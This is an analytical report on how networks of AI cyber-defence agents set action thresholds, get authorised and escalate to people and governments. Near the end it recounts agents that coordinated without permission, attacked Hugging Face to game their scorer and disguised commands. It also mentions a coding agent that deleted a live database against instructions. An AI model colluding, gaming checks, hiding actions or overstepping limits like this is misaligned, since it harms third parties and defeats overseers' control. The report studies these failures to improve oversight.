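If the score were a true probability, a threshold of 0.7 would suit an action that did 70 per cent as much harm as it prevented. It would be much too high for a log entry or a short block, and slightly too low for action C. Averaging also understates agreement, as it does with warnings. Three sources that each score 0.6 produce a combined score of 0.6, which is too low to trigger action.

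The system can reverse its actions after a false alarm, which makes a low threshold safer for actions that can be undone. It also learns which response to choose, and Roy says this balances security against disruption. But he describes rewards for speed and accuracy and mentions no penalty for disrupting the business.

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four separate limits for defending critical infrastructure. The system must restrict its own actions and hand the decision to a person if too much time has passed, its confidence is too low, the risk is too high or the effects on others are too large. Unlike under the cost-loss rule, high confidence cannot compensate for a large effect on a neighbouring grid. They give no numerical values, leaving operators and regulators to set the tolerances, but suggest checking these afterwards by counting needless referrals and cases the system should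 have referred but did not.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, consider a different decision, which is when a developer should restrict an AI model because of its hacking abilities. They criticise developers for using yes-or-no cut-offs and vague terms such as "meaningful" assistance. They propose using a Bayesian network instead, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables feeding into it. They sketch one for phishing, with variables such as how convincing AI-written messages are and how well filters detect them. New evidence about any variable updates the probabilities of the others, and varying the inputs shows which ones matter most.

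A network of this kind could also help with live defence. It could include a variable for "the shared model has made a mistake", linked to the warnings of every agent that uses the model. The network would need regular maintenance. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce and that experts often disagree. Even a good network would supply only *p*, so the operator would still need *C* and *L* to decide what to do.

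### When the probability is wrong

The threshold is only as useful as the probability that the agent compares with it. The example assumed one attack in 10,000 hours, but nobody knows the true rate of a new kind of attack. At one in 100,000 hours, two warnings would give a probability of 9 per cent, just short of the threshold for B. At one in 1,000, they would give 91 per cent and justify shutting the service. Independent warnings reduce the problem because each one multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, so one extra warning makes up for an assumed base rate that is about 100 times too high.

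When costs are uncertain, *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) recommends trying a range of cost ratios and reporting where the decision changes. After two warnings, for instance, shutting down the service is worthwhile only if it costs less than 49 per cent of the loss it would prevent. An operator who cannot put a figure on either may still be able to say whether the shutdown would cost less than half as much as the loss.

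An agent's stated confidence may not be a reliable probability. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 threats it rates at 80 per cent turn out to be real. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) describes the cost-loss rule as optimal for perfectly calibrated forecasts. The study calculated the value of its forecasts at many thresholds instead of adopting *C/L* as its working threshold.

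Owners of defending agents could do the same with past incidents, but at one attack in 10,000 hours, collecting 100 attacks would take more than a century. Pooling records or staging mock attacks would be faster. The false alarm rate is easier to measure because that takes only data from normal operation. *OT-DETECT* (2026), which detects attacks on computer-controlled physical equipment, sets its threshold this way. This controls how often the alarm sounds without an attack, but does not establish how likely an attack is when the alarm sounds.

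Language models may also fail to act on their own probability estimates. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small models on 200 cases from fields such as medicine, finance and equipment failure. They first asked each model for the probability of an event, then gave it the same evidence with the costs of two possible mistakes and asked it to choose an action. The correct thresholds ranged from 9 to 91 per cent.

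When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning the stakes also changed the probabilities they stated, although the evidence was the same. In another test, the researchers removed one or both costs from half the cases, so that no decision was justified in those cases. The untrained models, again without step-by-step reasoning, correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11 to 43 per cent of all cases.

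Training helped considerably. The best arrangement used one model to check that both costs were present and another to make the decision, and it was right in 88 to 99 per cent of cases for five of the six models. Larger models may need less help, since the paper describes frontier models as imperfect but fairly coherent. An owner could also avoid the problem by asking the model only for a probability, without mentioning the stakes, and having ordinary software compare it with *C/L*. With either remedy, the original probability could still be inaccurate.

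The method of combining probabilities can also decide the outcome. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that common formulas can combine reports of 30 and 80 per cent into anything from 55 to 86 per cent. The average, 55 per cent, is right if only one report applies and each is equally likely to be that one. The figure of 86 per cent is right if the reports concern two independent attacks and the question is whether at least one is real. A test with a 50 per cent threshold would not reveal the difference, because both figures are above it. Action C has a threshold of 80 per cent, so the service would be shut at 86 per cent but stay open at 55 per cent.

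### Whose costs count

The rule adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. An owner that counts only its own costs and losses will set some thresholds too low and others too high. For example, if an organisation has already lost its data and is now infecting others, disconnecting would cost it 100 and save it nothing, so its own threshold is never met. If disconnecting would save other organisations 5,000, the right threshold for the group is 2 per cent.

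If the service is shut down, organisations that never installed the poisoned update would pay 480 each for no benefit. They could be compensated from the surplus the shutdown produces. At a probability of 99 per cent, the shutdown averts an expected loss of 594,000 at a cost of 480,000, leaving a surplus of 114,000. If 200 organisations had not installed the update, reimbursing them would take 96,000 of that. At exactly 80 per cent, there is no surplus from which to reimburse them, so they would have good reason to object.

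Many small decisions can also add up to a large one. If all 1,000 agents disconnect at their own threshold of 10 per cent, the service is in effect shut down, at a probability far below the 80 per cent required for a deliberate shutdown. Armesto and Kolb note that every step in a sequence can be permitted even when the sequence as a whole is not, and they add a separate check on cumulative risk. In the example, such a check might limit how many organisations can disconnect automatically before the operator has to decide about the whole service.

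Rare catastrophes make *L* hard to estimate, because the average loss can depend mostly on a guess about an event that may never have happened. If 99 attacks in 100 cost an organisation 1,000 each and the hundredth costs a million, the average loss is 10,990 rather than 1,000, and the threshold for disconnecting falls from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

Some decision-makers care more about the worst cases than the average. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) compares the usual threshold with one based on conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The two thresholds are the same only if the ratio between the losses from the two kinds of mistake is the same in the worst cases as on average. Giving more weight to the worst cases can raise the threshold if the action could itself be catastrophic, for example if a shutdown cut hospitals off from patient records.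 Jackson and colleagues say of AI risks in general that what counts as intolerable is a choice for society and cannot be settled by statistics.

### Attackers who stay below the threshold

An attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay just under it. If each organisation blocks a sender after 50 failed logins, the attacker can stop at 49 and move to the next, making 49,000 attempts across all 1,000 organisations. Activity that scores 0.69 would produce no response from AgenticCyber.

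The cumulative-sum test is harder to evade because small signs add up, but an attacker can still gain more by acting slowly. For a signal with normally distributed noise, halving the size of the disturbance cuts the information per observation, *D*, to a quarter. Suppose *D* is 0.1 when a thief takes 100 records a second. With a threshold of 22, the agent detects the theft after 220 seconds, by which time the thief has 22,000 records. At 50 records a second, detection takes 880 seconds and the thief gets 44,000.

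*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) points out that the standard results on detection delay assume the attack stays the same however strict the limit on false alarms is. The paper instead studies an attacker whose behaviour depends on that limit.

A defender can lower the threshold for actions that do little harm if mistaken and keep it higher for others, since lowering it for every action would bring back the false alarms. If an agent blocks a sender for an hour when the probability of an attack reaches 0.1 per cent, an attacker can do very little without triggering a response. Varying the threshold at random also helps, because the attacker then has to leave a wider margin.

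Pooling evidence works well against attackers who spread their activity thinly, as it did against the slow worm that Ganesh and colleagues simulated. Forty-nine failed logins at one organisation may mean little, but 49,000 from the same sender across the network are easy to recognise. Owners can also make slow attacks less rewarding by replacing passwords and keys regularly. A stolen password that expires after a day is much less useful to a thief who must spread an attack over a month to stay hidden.

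## Who authorises the response

An action may be forbidden even if it is worth taking. Owners need to agree before an attack on who may do what, because they will have little time to negotiate during one.

### Four separate permissions

To declare a threat is to decide that something counts as an attack, so that the rules for attacks apply. To order an action is to choose what to do about it. Whoever gives the order also needs authority over the systems it affects, and somebody must have the authority to end the action. PyPI's administrators held all four powers over their own library when they withdrew the poisoned versions of Agent Framework. Among 1,000 separate owners, the powers could be divided like this:

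| | A: block a sender for an hour | B: disconnect one organisation | C: shut the service for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the threat | The organisation's agent | The agent, after two independent warnings | The operator's staff |
| Who orders the action | The agent | The agent, within limits its owner has set | Two of the operator's three duty managers |
| Whose systems it touches | The organisation's | The organisation's | The operator's, and through them everyone's |
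| Who ends it | A timer or the owner | The owner | Two duty managers |

The power to cancel an agent's authority is hard to guarantee once the agent has delegated it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity, describes agents that pass part of their authority to sub-agents, which may pass it on again. Some credentials let agents do this without contacting the issuer, so there is no clear way to cancel the authority all the way down the chain. If an owner told its main agent to stop, the sub-agents might keep blocking traffic. The paper suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of operations, since a fast agent can do a lot before a time limit expires. A sub-agent with permission to block 20 senders could then block no more than 20, even if the cancellation arrived late.

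### Approving each action

If a person must approve every action, a mistaken or manipulated agent can do nothing by itself. But reaching that person and explaining the situation takes time, and a large number of alarms can make the delay very long.

The 1,000 agents in the example produce about ten false alarms an hour. One person who needs ten minutes to judge each alarm can clear six an hour, so the backlog grows by four an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 32 warnings are waiting, which is more than five hours' work, and a real warning that arrives then goes to the back of the queue. With two people the queue stops growing, but if warnings arrive at random, each still waits about 11 minutes on average for review. A third person cuts the wait to about a minute. But judging a warning takes ten minutes and the theft takes five, so no number of reviewers working this way could prevent it.

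The reviewers would also see about 100,000 false alarms for every real attack. People in this position tend to stop checking. South calls this consent fatigue and warns that users will approve requests by reflex. Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) is a specification for software that checks agents' actions before they run. Errico adds that attackers can exploit the approval step by forging a request, or by showing the reviewer one action while the system carries out another.

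To keep reviewers alert, Ghanem (2026) suggests in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that they record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that managers plant faults among the real cases to see who catches them. A reviewer who never overrules a system with a known error rate is probably not checking its recommendations. These measures take time, so they suit rare and slow decisions like action C better than a stream of ten alarms an hour.

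### A chance to veto

A veto period lets people stop obvious mistakes without making every action wait for a reply, and everyone knows in advance how long the delay will be. But if nobody is watching, for example at three in the morning, a mistaken disconnection will go ahead. Requiring approval would prevent that, but an attack would then continue until someone replied.

Even a short veto period can be expensive. A theft that costs 1,000 units over five minutes costs 200 a minute, and a needless disconnection costs 100. Suppose a reviewer could catch every false alarm within one minute. Waiting for that minute would be worthwhile only if

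*200p < 100(1 − p)*

or in other words if the probability of an attack, *p*, is below a third. After two independent warnings it is 49 per cent, so the agent should disconnect at once.

When an action is easy to reverse, it is often better to act first and let the owner object afterwards. If the harm from being disconnected builds up gradually, a mistaken disconnection that the owner reverses within a minute does little damage.

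### Limits set in advance

Pre-authorised limits let an agent act without waiting for approval. Ghanem calls these limits an *action envelope*, which an accountable person sets. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a similar autonomy envelope. An action can be included only if the organisation can reverse it soon enough to tolerate a mistake. People audit a sample of these actions afterwards. The agent must wait for approval before taking any action outside the envelope, and may not take the action if it cannot wait.

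Ghanem assigns each action a degree of autonomy by five criteria:

- how much harm it does if it is wrong;
- whether and how fast people can reverse it;
- how the time available compares with the time a competent person needs;
- whether an independent check exists;
- whether an attacker can influence the information behind it.

The five-minute theft leaves half the time a reviewer needs, so individual approval is not feasible. Blocking a sender with automatic expiry qualifies for the envelope. Isolating a live machine qualifies only if somebody has tested its automatic restoration, so whether action B qualifies depends more on a reconnection drill than on the agent's confidence. Changing the envelope itself is always a decision for people. Ghanem's framework rests on argument rather than experiment, and each organisation has to decide what counts as "high" harm.

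*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested limits of this kind in a simulation. Each agent had a file listing the actions it could request, and ordinary software rejected any report that was badly formed or requested an action not on the list. In 13 of 18 simulated attacks on a small company network, the software accepted the agent's request to block the attacker's connection, and the attack got no further than the first machine. The software accepted these requests between 26 and 76 seconds after the agent received its first instructions.

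In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files. In one of these, the agent decided that the evidence did not confirm an attack. In the other four, the software rejected the agent's report because of its format. One of those agents had produced eight intermediate reports but left the report out of its final answer. The limits stopped a badly formed order from changing the network, but they also left the network undefended. Every trial contained an attack, so the false alarm rate could not be measured.

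Barbieri and colleagues also point out that actions with different reach need different review. Quarantining one user's session affects one person, blocking a subnet affects a section of a network, and adding an entry to a global blocklist affects everybody. They propose a coordinator to reconcile recommendations at these different levels, but have not tested one.

Limits fail in situations their author did not foresee. Errico's example is an agent that may read customer records and may send email, and leaks the records by doing one after the other. The defensive equivalent is a thousand permitted disconnections that together amount to a shutdown. In doubtful cases, Errico's specification lets the checking software defer an action until more information arrives. This works well for, say, an unscheduled change of passwords. During an attack, the attacker carries on while the action is deferred,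 so it makes sense to combine deferral with a short block.

### Several approvers

Requiring more than one person protects against an approver who is mistaken, dishonest or impersonated. It need not be slower, if the rule leaves some slack. Suppose that each duty manager has an 80 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker controls a given manager's account:

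| Rule | Approval possible within ten minutes | Attacker can approve alone |
|---|---|---|
| One named manager | 80% | 1% |
| Both of two managers | 64% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three managers | 90% | 0.03% |

The third rule is better than a single approver in both respects. The figures apply only if the managers fail independently, which would not be true if all three relied on the same login service and the attacker disabled it.

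Microsoft researchers Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026) describe a working system of this kind in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*. The system controls more than 20 AI agents in a large cloud provider's network. The agents can read information about core systems but cannot change them. An agent that finds a fix passes it to a reviewed and tested playbook, which has limited permission to make changes. The most dangerous changes need approval from several people, and the approval covers only one operation.

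An AI agent cannot even start that approval process. Malik and colleagues argue that a system whose behaviour is not fully predictable should never be able to authorise its own high-risk actions, however good its record. The rule also prevents a faulty or manipulated agent from flooding the approvers with requests. In the example, agents could send their evidence to the operator, but a person would have to request the shutdown.

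The researchers report that the agents made no unauthorised changes in eight months, and that the system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to exceed permissions. Checking a request took about three milliseconds, and the system refused 0.3 per cent of legitimate requests. These figures, which are the company's own, show that the restrictions held, but not that the playbooks made the right changes. The design also has a weakness at night, because each agent acts for a person who has to be logged in.

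### Each owner decides

Under local consent, each owner decides whether to act on a warning. A false warning cannot directly disconnect anyone, and an attacker who takes over the body that distributes warnings gains no control over the members' systems. The speed of the response depends on each owner. One may wait for a meeting, while another may have already instructed its agent to disconnect after three warnings from agents that run different models.

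An owner may refuse to authorise a response, as an infected organisation might if it has no more data of its own to lose. To limit this problem, the group could make some minimum protection a condition of membership and let each owner decide on anything further.

Malik and colleagues found this division practical inside one company. In the fourth month, they let each team write the access rules for its own tools, subject to company-wide restrictions that no team could override. The median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. Teams with the same employer have more reason to cooperate than competing companies do, so the result may not hold for 1,000 separate owners.

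### Approval now or limits beforehand

People who agree that humans should control defending agents disagree about when humans should decide. Some want a person to approve every consequential action. Others, including South and Ghanem, would have people make most of those decisions in advance, when they design the system and set its limits.

The main argument for approval is that a person may know something that nobody considered when writing the limits. The "attack" may be a planned migration, or the organisation may be a hospital with an operation in progress. A person can also draw on information from outside the model, which matters because an attacker who fools the model also fools every check that depends on it. Ghanem replies that a reviewer who reads the model's verdict first tends to adopt its assumptions and is then no longer an independent check. He expects that when there are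 many alarms, auditing a sample of well-limited actions would catch more mistakes than having a person approve each one. This is a hypothesis, and he proposes an experiment that could refute it. It has little bearing on action C, which might come up once in several years and so would not overload reviewers.

The best argument for deciding at design time is that people can then take advice, run tests and consider the effects on others, whereas during an attack they may have only minutes and incomplete information. The counterargument is that any mistake in the limits will recur at machine speed, in every organisation that copied them, before anyone notices. This objection is much weaker if only reversible actions are authorised in advance, because a mistake then disrupts service for hours rather than causing permanent damage.

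The remaining dispute is over urgent actions that nobody can reverse. Ghanem would not let the agent take them and would accept the resulting loss. The governance latency gap is an argument for letting it, at least where the attack would do worse damage that is also permanent. In cyber defence, a reversible substitute is often available, such as disconnecting servers instead of wiping them, so there are probably few disputed cases. The case for advance limits is therefore strong for actions A and B, but people should decide on C, even if that sometimes means a shutdown comes too late.

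Governments appear to prefer that a person approve each response. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) reported in October, in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, that every publicly disclosed government defensive AI system they found detects threats and raises alerts but leaves each action to an analyst. Their three examples are all American: threat-hunting tools at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency's Turbine family, and pilot projects at the Department of Homeland Security. They do not explain how they searched, and they would have missed secret systems, so governments may be less cautious than this suggests. Companies already automate some responses on their own platforms, as GitHub did with its abuse monitor.

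Nayak and colleagues also acknowledge a difficulty with their standard, which gives most weight to whether a person can override the system in real time. Defensive systems are often designed without such an override because their value depends on speed. The researchers leave open whether to count this as a failing or to write a separate standard for defence that gives more weight to predictable behaviour and later audit.

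### The edge of one's own network

An owner cannot give its agent powers that the owner does not have. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both make it a crime to break into someone else's computer, and neither has an exception for victims who want to stop an attack or recover their data. The ban also makes practical sense, because the machine that appears to be attacking often belongs to another victim.

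An agent may be allowed to act on other people's systems if they consent. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies use defensive measures on their own systems and, with written consent, on other people's. It excluded measures that would substantially harm the systems of anyone who had not agreed. Consent can also come from a contract. Customers who store code on GitHub, for example, have accepted terms that allow GitHub to remove it. Actions A and B stay inside the organisation's own network. The operator can lawfully take Action C if its contracts allow it to suspend the service.

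Governments can go further where the law permits. In April 2021, a US court allowed the FBI to delete attackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange email servers without asking the owners first. The FBI removed only those tools and left the underlying flaw for the owners to fix.

A lawful action can still harm others. If a hospital's agent disconnects the hospital from a laboratory and a patient's results arrive late, the hospital cannot blame its software. Ghanem notes that current rules hold a named person or organisation responsible, and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite being explicitly told to make no changes. The chief executive of the agent's supplier publicly answered for it. In a dispute over a mistaken disconnection, a court would probably ask whether the owner had taken reasonable care, for instance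 by testing how to reconnect.

The position is clearer for states in one respect, because under the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the conduct of a state body is the conduct of the state. Nayak and colleagues point out that this holds whether a person or a machine carried out the act. If a ministry's agent unlawfully disabled a hospital abroad, the state would be responsible. If the state had worked through a private company that was not a state body, the victim would have to show that the state effectively controlled the operation, which is much harder.

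Responsibility is hardest to assign when many owners contribute. Suppose one organisation's agent sends a false alarm, a second organisation disconnects because of it, and a third loses money. Under local consent, responsibility falls on the second organisation, which made the decision. But if 40 agents contributed to a pooled estimate, perhaps no single warning was decisive. Members could agree beforehand to protect anyone who sends a warning in good faith and to share the cost of mistakes. The 2015 Act did part of this by protecting companies from lawsuits over threat information that they shared according to its rules.

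### When a person and a machine disagree

Two lawful orders can still conflict, which has proved dangerous in aviation. Airliners carry TCAS, the traffic collision avoidance system, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When two equipped aircraft are about to collide, their units exchange signals so that one issues an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. The separately owned machines coordinate the response, but the pilots carry it out, usually with 15 to 35 seconds to act.

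On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height above Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he did not know about the TCAS instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

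German investigators found that the international, national and airline rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A consistent rule giving priority to either TCAS or the controller would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had obeyed only the controller, the Russian jet would have passed below the DHL plane, whose crew he had not told to change height. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise.

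Defending agents could produce the same kind of conflict. Suppose the operator in the example tells all 1,000 organisations to stay connected because it is about to send a repair through the service. Half of the agents have already disconnected their organisations, which miss the repair and are still vulnerable when they reconnect. The other half receive the repair but are exposed until it arrives. A rule giving precedence to either the operator or the agents could avoid this, as long as everyone followed it and the operator planned the repair around it.

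Aviation gives the machine's instruction precedence because its information is only seconds old and each aircraft relies on the other to make the opposite manoeuvre. The case for giving defending agents general precedence is weaker, because they raise many false alarms and an attacker can feed them misleading evidence. A reasonable compromise would let an agent's reversible action stand for a few minutes, after which the owner's decision prevails. The agent should also report the action to the operator immediately, so that nobody gives orders without knowing about it, as the controller did.

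### Coordination that nobody authorised

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but hundreds of them worked together without permission. Although they were attacking rather than defending, the episode shows how agents can acquire a common purpose of their own.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

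Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they began looking for ways to trick the program that scored them. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and others delegated their work further. The agents developed commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another. The group therefore had its own rules for ordering and stopping work, which neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had authorised.

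The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined because they expected it to help the group. Some also put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others, occasionally after "recruiter" agents pressed them to. This is a particular concern for local consent, because an owner may assume that its agent will protect the owner's interests when the agent has in effect agreed to sacrifice them for the network.

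People at OpenAI had the authority to stop the agents and several chances to do so. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, during an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced the alert to the evaluation and saw the agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline and resumed testing on 7 July. The company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and told Hugging Face the next day.

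Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The staff on call in June had to judge how serious the behaviour was. Under a rule that any contact between supposedly isolated agents counts as a threat, they would have had grounds to stop the run without making that judgement.

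The agents treated the scoring program, which was meant to check their work, as an obstacle. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. If defending agents could decide for themselves what counts as a threat, they might treat a monitoring tool or a shutdown order as an obstacle too. Ghanem argues that only the people a system serves are entitled to decide what it ought to do. On that view, agents may report that an event fits a definition of a threat, but only people may change the definition.

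METR also found that agents disguised some of the commands they ran in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The examples it found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But pre-authorised limits depend on people being able to check afterwards what an agent did, so the records must be kept where the agent cannot alter them.

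## Passing a decision up to operators, companies and governments

A defending agent can handle most warnings within its pre-authorised limits. Some decisions should go to a person, who may have to pass them on to a company that serves all the owners, or to a government.

### When a decision should leave the agents

The simplest case is an action beyond the agent's limits, such as shutting the service for all 1,000 organisations (action C).

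Conflicting evidence is another reason to pass a decision up, even though Bayes' rule gives an answer whatever the agents report. In the example, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.99, or 1/99, which exactly cancels one warning. If two of three agents warn and the other finds nothing, the probability of an attack is about 1 per cent. But such a split has a probability of only about 3 per cent during an attack and 0.03 per cent at other times, so when it happens, the assumptions behind the calculation may well be wrong. Perhaps the update has reached only some organisations, or an attacker has disabled one agent's sensors, and a person can check. With three chosen agents, this would happen about three times in 10,000 hours, so the checks would take little work.

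Agents should also escalate decisions that affect other owners, since an agent may consider only what its own owner stands to lose. Someone who answers to all the owners, such as the operator, is in a better position to decide.

Finally, people should make the decision if the harm may be permanent, which is often hard to judge at the start. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) divides recovery into four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring what society has lost, such as trust in institutions. Assessors can judge the first stage within hours, but the last may take years. At each stage, assessors estimate *D*, the fraction of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 to 1. They start with the worst value that fits the evidence and lower it as they learn more.

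Suppose a thief has copied customer records from 40 organisations. Blocking the thief brings *D* close to 0 for the first stage, but nobody can make the records secret again, so the worst-case value for the last stage stays near 1. Starting from the worst case will cause some needless escalations, but it prevents anyone from dismissing an incident while there is still time to act on it.

### What to send, and what to do while waiting

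The person who receives the decision may have ten minutes and know nothing about the incident. For the poisoned update, a useful message to the operator's duty managers might contain:

- *The decision:* whether to shut the service for all 1,000 organisations, with an answer needed by 14:20.
- *The evidence:* between 14:02 and 14:06, three agents running different models detected the update reading stored passwords. The logs are attached.
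- *The probability:* 99 per cent if the agents make independent mistakes, but 49 per cent if they share one false alarm in a hundred.
- *Action so far:* the agents have blocked the sender until 15:06 and disconnected three organisations.
- *The stakes:* a shutdown costs 480,000 units and would avert a loss of 600,000. About 200 organisations have not installed the update and would gain nothing.
- *If nobody answers:* the service stays open and the block remains.
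- *How to reverse a shutdown:* who can reopen the service, and how long that takes.

The message gives two probabilities because the three agents may share a weakness, and that determines whether the 80 per cent threshold for a shutdown is met. A manager may be able to find out by calling the agents' suppliers.

A report to a regulator can be much shorter. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents". According to the legal database Counsel Stack, the state's reporting form must include four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An official could open a file with this information but would need more to decide on a shutdown.

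While they wait for a decision, the agents should keep any reversible protections in place, collect more evidence and copy logs to where an attacker cannot delete them. They should send updates only when something important changes, since 40 agents repeating the same request would make the change easy to miss. An hour-long block may expire before anybody replies, so the limits should specify whether an agent may renew it and how many times.

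Everyone needs to know in advance what happens if no reply comes. In the earlier example, there was a 90 per cent chance that at least two of three duty managers would answer within ten minutes. If each manager who has not answered is equally likely to do so in the next ten minutes, that chance rises to more than 99 per cent after twenty. In the remaining cases, a sensible default is to continue reversible protective measures and take no irreversible action.

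A ministry will usually take longer to reply than the operator, so escalating to a government does little to help the first victims. It can help later victims if a campaign lasts for weeks, as the thefts of AI keys did in the autumn of 2026.

### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez and colleagues designed their framework to decide when an AI incident needs the attention of more than one country. It has three possible outcomes. *Escalate* means that countries need to coordinate their response, *alert* means that they should share information or offer help, and *discard* means that no international response is needed. Assessors apply eight criteria in order:

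1. *AI causation.* Did an AI system help to cause the incident? Assessors record their confidence as high, medium or low.
2. *Scope.* Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems? The framework adds no exclusions of its own.
3. *Immediate escalation.* Did an AI system help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did someone steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model? Has the developer lost control? Any of these leads to escalation, even without confirmed harm.
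4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors judge the whole group together.
5. *Harm.* Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. *Spread across borders.* Does containing the incident require action in other countries?
7. *Irreversible harm.* Will permanent damage in one country have consequences for others, even if the incident has stopped spreading?
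8. *Near miss.* Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems may share? This leads to an alert.

The first criterion would be a mistake in a defence network, because it would exclude the attack if human hackers had written the poisoned update without AI, no matter how many countries it reached.

Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten documented incidents. For each, they asked which criterion would have led to escalation and what evidence was available at different times. They then varied the details to see what would change the outcome.

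| Outcome | Incidents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Escalate | Sexual deepfakes made without consent; psychological harm from chatbots | Severe when assessed as a group |
| Escalate | Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; poisoning of models' data | A pattern that crossed borders and was hard to reverse |
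| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an autonomous agent acting against its intended goals | A risk to others, but below the threshold for escalation |
| Discard | Military AI targeting | Legal exclusion |
| Discard | An alleged plot using the poison ricin; a failure to pass on a credible warning | Met no condition for escalation or an alert |

The framework worked best on the espionage case, a distinct event in which AI had an identifiable role. Two of the other escalations are doubtful. The deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored level 3 in several categories, but the fifth criterion requires level 4 in a single category, and the framework has no rule for combining categories. The researchers counted both as escalated because they judged the combined harm to be severe, but an assessor who applied the scale literally would not have escalated either.

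The ricin case is awkward too, because help with such a weapon is one of the conditions for immediate escalation. Under the framework's rules, the assessors could discard it only if they found that AI played no causal role, or if any help AI gave fell short of that condition and revealed no weakness elsewhere. A discarded incident may still have been harmful. The failure to pass on a warning, for example, could have been very serious for one country without requiring a response from others.

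The same team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and scored them, so the test is better evidence of the framework's gaps than of its accuracy. The test also does not estimate how often the framework would escalate something trivial.

### What the law requires

None of the main legal rules was written for a network of defending agents, but they show how legislators have chosen their triggers.

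| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest AI models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major incident affecting a critical service | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and within 24 hours of discovery |
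| International Health Regulations | Countries | One case of a listed disease, or another event that meets set criteria | 24 hours after assessment |

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is harmed. The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill records that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

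This leaves out a lot, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the attack would probably qualify only as deception, if at all. Even that is doubtful, because the agents' stated aim in disguising commands was to fool an automated scorer rather than people.

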